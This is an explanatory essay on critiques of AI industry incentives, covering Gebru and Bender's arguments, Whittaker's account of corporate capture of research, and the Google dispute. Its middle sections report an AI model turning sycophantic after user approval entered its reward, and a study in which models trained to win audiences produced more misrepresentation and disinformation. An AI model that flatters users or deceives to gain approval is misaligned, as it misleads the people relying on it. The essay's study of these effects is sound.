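Two years after the Stochastic Parrots paper, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) described the race to larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" (quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They were responding to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary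 digital minds and ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the taking of data on a huge scale. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. In May 2023, Gebru told an interviewer that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure, and that "we need something better than just a profit motive" (Fortune, 2023).

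In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that companies have an incentive to make customers believe that a product's abilities come from the machine or its engineers, and so to hide the badly paid people who label data and rate answers. Mercor, a firm that supplies AI companies with such workers, reached a valuation of $10 billion in late 2025. Bender also repeats the 2021 claim that models reproduce the dominant worldview in their training data, and adds that this benefits people who already gain from the existing order.

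Bender's history of the race for scale does not fit well with the 2023 statement. She traces the race to the 1980s, when Robert Mercer, a pioneer of data-driven language processing, declared that "there's no data like more data", and to a 2012 result in image recognition. Researchers wanted data in bulk because it worked, and a university with a large enough budget would probably have scraped much the same web. The profit motive better explains the budgets. Bender cites an estimate that investment in data centres rose from $26 billion in 2023 to $57 billion in 2024. The profit motive may also explain why so little of the money went on documentation, which few customers ask for.

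### After the parrots

The paper is best known for another claim, that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Language models have since advanced much further than that phrase suggests. They write working software and have proved theorems that mathematicians had long left open. Bender still maintains that they only manipulate the form of language. The argument about values doesn't depend on whether she is right, because a system can repeat a prejudice whether or not it understands it.

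The cost argument for value lock has held up less well. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of an update that went wrong. Developers also release entirely new models far more often than Bender and colleagues thought feasible. Some lock may remain, since newer models are trained partly on text that older ones generated, a loop that Bender and colleagues foresaw. But a company no longer has to wait years to change how its chatbot talks about a subject.

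The company usually makes such changes in post-training. It starts with a model that has already learned from bulk text and trains it further on examples of good answers. Then it has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI says the factors in the score include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. As with the feeds, somebody has to decide how much each factor counts.

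OpenAI chose the values in its Model Spec deliberately, rather than leaving them to chance in scraped web text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users give instructions within those limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The written values are still only aims, and OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

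Post-training may also miss prejudices that developers don't think to check for. Bender and colleagues pointed out that anyone auditing a model for bias has to decide beforehand which groups to ask about, and that most audits started from categories in American discrimination law, such as race and gender. Developers face the same limit when they write and score answers, so they could correct a model on the subjects they check and leave prejudices from the training text in place elsewhere.

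### When users' approval sets the score

If developers now choose a model's values, the profit motive could influence that choice directly. The clearest example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used to train the model. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

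An example with invented scores shows the effect. A user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 for likely approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone. But if approval counts for half as much as the main signal, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.05 to 1.00, and training makes answers like it more common.

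A new version of GPT‑4o did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of those used to decide on the launch measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and began the release on Thursday 24 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

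The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so a measured signal overrode a written value. That supports the critics, with some reservations. The signal measured approval rather than revenue, and OpenAI's account does not mention sales. A charity that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up clicks would have run the same risk, much as a well-meaning company can misread clicks on a feed. But a business that depends on subscriptions has a constant reason to trust signs that customers are pleased, and OpenAI trusted them over its own experts. It then withdrew a product that its test users had liked, and its account does not show whether it did so out of principle or embarrassment.

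It also leaves out how much weight each signal had. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposed documenting training data in 2021. On this evidence, the scoring should be documented too, since a reader of the Model Spec could not have predicted what happened in April 2025.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested commercial pressure more directly. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They told the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the majority's choice. In a second method, which the table shows, the writing model also learned to predict the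 simulated audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for falsehoods and other faults.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won against the untrained model | Fault | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
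| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. In sales the changes were tiny. Qwen went from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to 13 and won hardly any more customers. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

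El and Zou found an increase in nine out of ten cases across both models and all the faults they looked for, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. They then repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The increase is therefore fairly consistent for exaggeration but unreliable for outright falsehood.

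The audiences were software, which can't tell when a product doesn't match its description. El and Zou did check one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulation's prediction. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show how buyers would react over time. Real customers who feel cheated return goods and leave bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

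The experiment is closer to what an advertiser or a campaign might do with a model than to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. That difference matters for the critics' case because an AI company's written values offer little protection if its customers can train the model to abandon them. El and Zou tried the same kind of training on one of OpenAI's models, through the service it sells to developers. OpenAI's system rejected the election job, but El and Zou found no comparable block on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

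## Meredith Whittaker: how company money shapes what is known about AI

El and Zou needed OpenAI's own service to test its safeguards, and much other AI research also relies on companies. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that technology companies, through the researchers who depend on them, limit what the public knows. Researchers or regulators are "captured" when they depend on an industry so much that they serve its interests. Whittaker had run Google's Open Research group and co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University.

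### The argument

Whittaker's account starts in 2012, when a program called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet used neural networks, a technique that was already decades old, but more data and computing power were now available. Whittaker thinks this explains most of what people have since called advances in AI. A few companies hold most of the data and computing power, partly because they had already gathered data for advertising. A university that wants to do prestigious work in AI therefore needs a company's computers, data or software. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes Whittaker's remark that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims".

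Companies also pay academics directly. Some professors draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name, and companies sponsor doctoral students and open offices on campuses. Whittaker argues that people in this position come to choose questions that suit the companies, and that those who ask hostile ones suffer for it. This can happen without anyone giving an order. For example, a doctoral student might suspect that a company's chatbot treats some customers worse than others. She can ask that company for computing time to prove it, or she can pick a thesis the company would be glad to support.

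Company influence over research affects the values of AI systems because developers mostly correct faults that somebody has found and measured. Researchers also design the tests on which developers compete, and developers build systems to do well on them. This influence works more slowly than changing a weight in a feed's formula, but it could affect every company's systems at once.

The history of AlexNet supports Whittaker's point about data and computing power, but not her point about companies. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it with two graphics cards made for video games and trained it on part of ImageNet, an academic collection of 14 million labelled images. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that ImageNet's creator, Fei-Fei Li, met considerable scepticism, and that a mentor told her she had taken the idea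 too far. Companies came to dominate later, once it was clear that more data and more machines kept producing better results.

### The Cold War parallel

Whittaker compares the influence of company money on AI research to that of the American military, which paid for much of the country's science during the Cold War. She argues that the armed forces used their money to shape what academics studied and to punish those who dissented. One of her examples is the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Washington Post reported in 1986 that an official was seeking like-minded scientists for the programme, and in 1992 that the army had accused one of the programme's critics of falsifying his credentials.

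Other accounts of the period are less stark. An essay in the magazine The Point describes military patronage as an exchange that "wasn't precisely Faustian", since science was very expensive and the state was the obvious source of money. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a new book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that some experts gained money and power by advising the government and advocating arms control. According to Wilson, a "doctrine of development without deployment" kept research funded. This suggests that a patron can tolerate critics as long as they don't ask it to stop development.

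Whittaker suspects that technology companies have learned this. In a passage that Antonio Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, circulated to a mailing list, she writes that companies fund and promote their weakest critics, often under the name of "AI ethics". Such work treats discrimination as a fault in the code. For example, a company might offer a "bias bounty", which pays people to find biases as software firms pay people to find security holes. Engineers then decide what counts as bias, and the process leaves out scholars without computer science training, who might ask whether anyone should build the system at all. In a remark on the AI Now Institute's website, Whittaker said, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue."

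Whittaker is almost as wary of public money. A US government commission on AI had called for "democratizing" access to computing power, but technology executives held many of its seats. The large cloud companies own most of the computers that a public scheme would rent, so the subsidy would end up with them. Her warning about how to spend the money is fair, but it leaves researchers with few alternatives, since the history she recounts shows that a state that owns its laboratories can also punish dissent.

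Whittaker argues that researchers and policymakers should name capture openly, including the compromises in their own work. According to Akshay Shah's summary of the essay on a personal blog, she also wants academics and technology workers to organise so that they can protect each other from retaliation. Even disclosure was rare at the time. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, a 2020 analysis, found that only a handful of papers carried a section on conflicts of interest. Disclosure would help readers judge a result, but it would not give researchers the computing resources they need.

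### The dispute at Google

A year before the essay appeared, Google had fallen out with the leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They and several colleagues had written the Stochastic Parrots paper, on the risks of large language models. Google was already using one such model in its search engine. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agreed Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper after she and her co-authors submitted it to a conference.

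Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. In that account, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported, the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided that it "ignored too much relevant research". In the part of the email printed in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Dean wrote that Gebru had demanded the name of everyone consulted in the review and their exact feedback, and had said that if Google refused, she would leave and work out an end date. Google treated this as a resignation and accepted it.

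Gebru denied that she had resigned. By her account, reported in Data Center Dynamics, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said that if there was none, she would leave after an appropriate time. Google ended her employment immediately and cut off her accounts. According to Information Age, a group of Google employees said the company's internal process had at first approved the paper. Google also objected to an email Gebru had written to a group of women employees and their allies, in which she said that change could not come from within and urged them to think about pressure from outside. NDTV reported that the company told her parts of this email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

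Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after locking her out of its systems for about a month. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Journalists reported that she had been using software to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

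Dean's complaint about the deadline may well be accurate, but a late submission is a better reason to delay a paper than to withdraw it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. The four named authors wrote in the published version's acknowledgements that seven people had done the work and that an employer had made some of them remove their names. Reuters also reported in December 2020, from internal documents, that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. Given this evidence, it seems unlikely that the dispute was about procedure.

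The dispute made the paper famous, even if Google meant to bury it, and Gebru started an independent institute, DAIR, with $3.7 million from foundations, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. But the public learned of the case because a well-known researcher objected publicly. It would not hear about a junior employee who dropped a paper after the same request. The case also concerns a company's own staff, while Whittaker's larger claim is about universities.

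### What the numbers on research show

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Across more than 3,500 sentences, they noted every quality that the writers presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Some 68% did not connect the work to any need of society, and 98% did not mention that it could do harm.

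Over the same decade, the share of these papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%. If company money produced the values, the earlier papers should have had noticeably different ones, but Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues left that comparison to later work. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) instead traces the field's narrow priorities to benchmarks, standard tests with a single score, which reward one or two qualities such as accuracy no matter who funds the research. The 2020 analysis of industry involvement found that company papers did discuss the social side of their technology.

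More recent figures for companies' share of research vary widely with the measure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counts papers that acknowledge company funding, which gives a minimum figure. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorts preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, by their authors' employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers publications and notable new models.

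| Measure | Year | Companies' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading conferences that acknowledge company funding | 2022 | 9% | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| AI publications of all kinds | 2024 | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| AI preprints with at least one company author, where the employer is known | 2025 | 35% | *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* |
| Notable new AI models | 2025 | 91.6% | Stanford HAI |

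Universities still write most AI papers, but companies build nearly all the important systems. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about 51% of the conference papers and companies about 10%, which counts against the idea that academics depend on company money. Company-funded papers had more influence, however. About 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may simply be because companies are good at picking strong laboratories.

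Since then companies have become less prominent among the most influential papers. Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 and six among those of 2024, not including papers written jointly with universities. Developers, nearly all of them companies, released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. In 2021 Whittaker worried mainly about companies steering academics' questions. Companies may now limit public knowledge more by withholding their own findings.

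### Capture of regulators

Whittaker also warned that policymakers would not have enough independent advice. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Stanford index, reported that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while academics' share has fallen sharply.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture that they had listed. These included lobbying, private meetings, hype and the "revolving door" through which officials move into industry jobs and back. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

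The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Some of the labels also come close to assuming the conclusion. "Government adopting industry framing" could describe either an official whom a company had won over or one who had thought about the matter and agreed.

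The researchers say they have not established how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. Showing causation would require a comparison, for instance between researchers who narrowly won a company grant and those who narrowly missed one, or between similar bills that companies did and did not fight. Counts of articles and authors can show that companies are present nearly everywhere, but not what would have happened without the companies.

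### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Whittaker's argument relies on researchers being short of computing power, but many say they are not. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Asked about their most significant project, 90% called talent very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and only a fifth would first buy computing power. They also reported dropping projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of computing power. Academics did not report using significantly less computing time than researchers in industry.

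This is a problem for her argument, but a smaller one than it seems. The same researchers credited computing power more than any other factor for the past decade's progress (59% strongly agreed), and they answered before ChatGPT existed. People who have already settled on topics they can afford to study will not report much of a shortage of computing power, and the survey could not count the questions they never took up. Talent also depends on money, since companies outbid universities for it. Gnewuch and Ruas cite research finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry.

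New methods have mattered too. According to OpenAI, by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's results with 44 times less computing than in 2012. Stanford HAI gives a recent example in OLMo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It rivals xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), largely because its developers selected the training data carefully. Shah adds that finding out how far scale could go was itself an achievement. In 2021 Whittaker put "advances" in quotation marks, which is hard to defend given what models can do now.

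She has since made a more careful version of the case. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) accept that scale is useful but argue that the field overvalues it and so neglects work on health, education and the climate. The progress of the past few years does not refute this claim, because the claim is about what researchers have neglected.

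### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and test it without the developer's permission, which would seem to make researchers much less dependent on developers. According to Stanford HAI, unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access through the developer's own interface. Some open-weight models, such as OLMo 3.1 Think, are also very good.

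David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West answered this objection in Nature in 2024. They accepted that open models allow some oversight and let people build on them, but argued that openness alone leaves power as concentrated as before. The open models that El and Zou trained support this argument, because they came from Alibaba and Meta, which have a great deal of computing power and could stop releasing models. The objection is stronger against Whittaker's argument about knowledge than against her argument about power, because a critic with access to a model can show that it is prejudiced without owning a data centre. She would still lack the training data in most cases, and the closed chatbots that most people use may behave differently.
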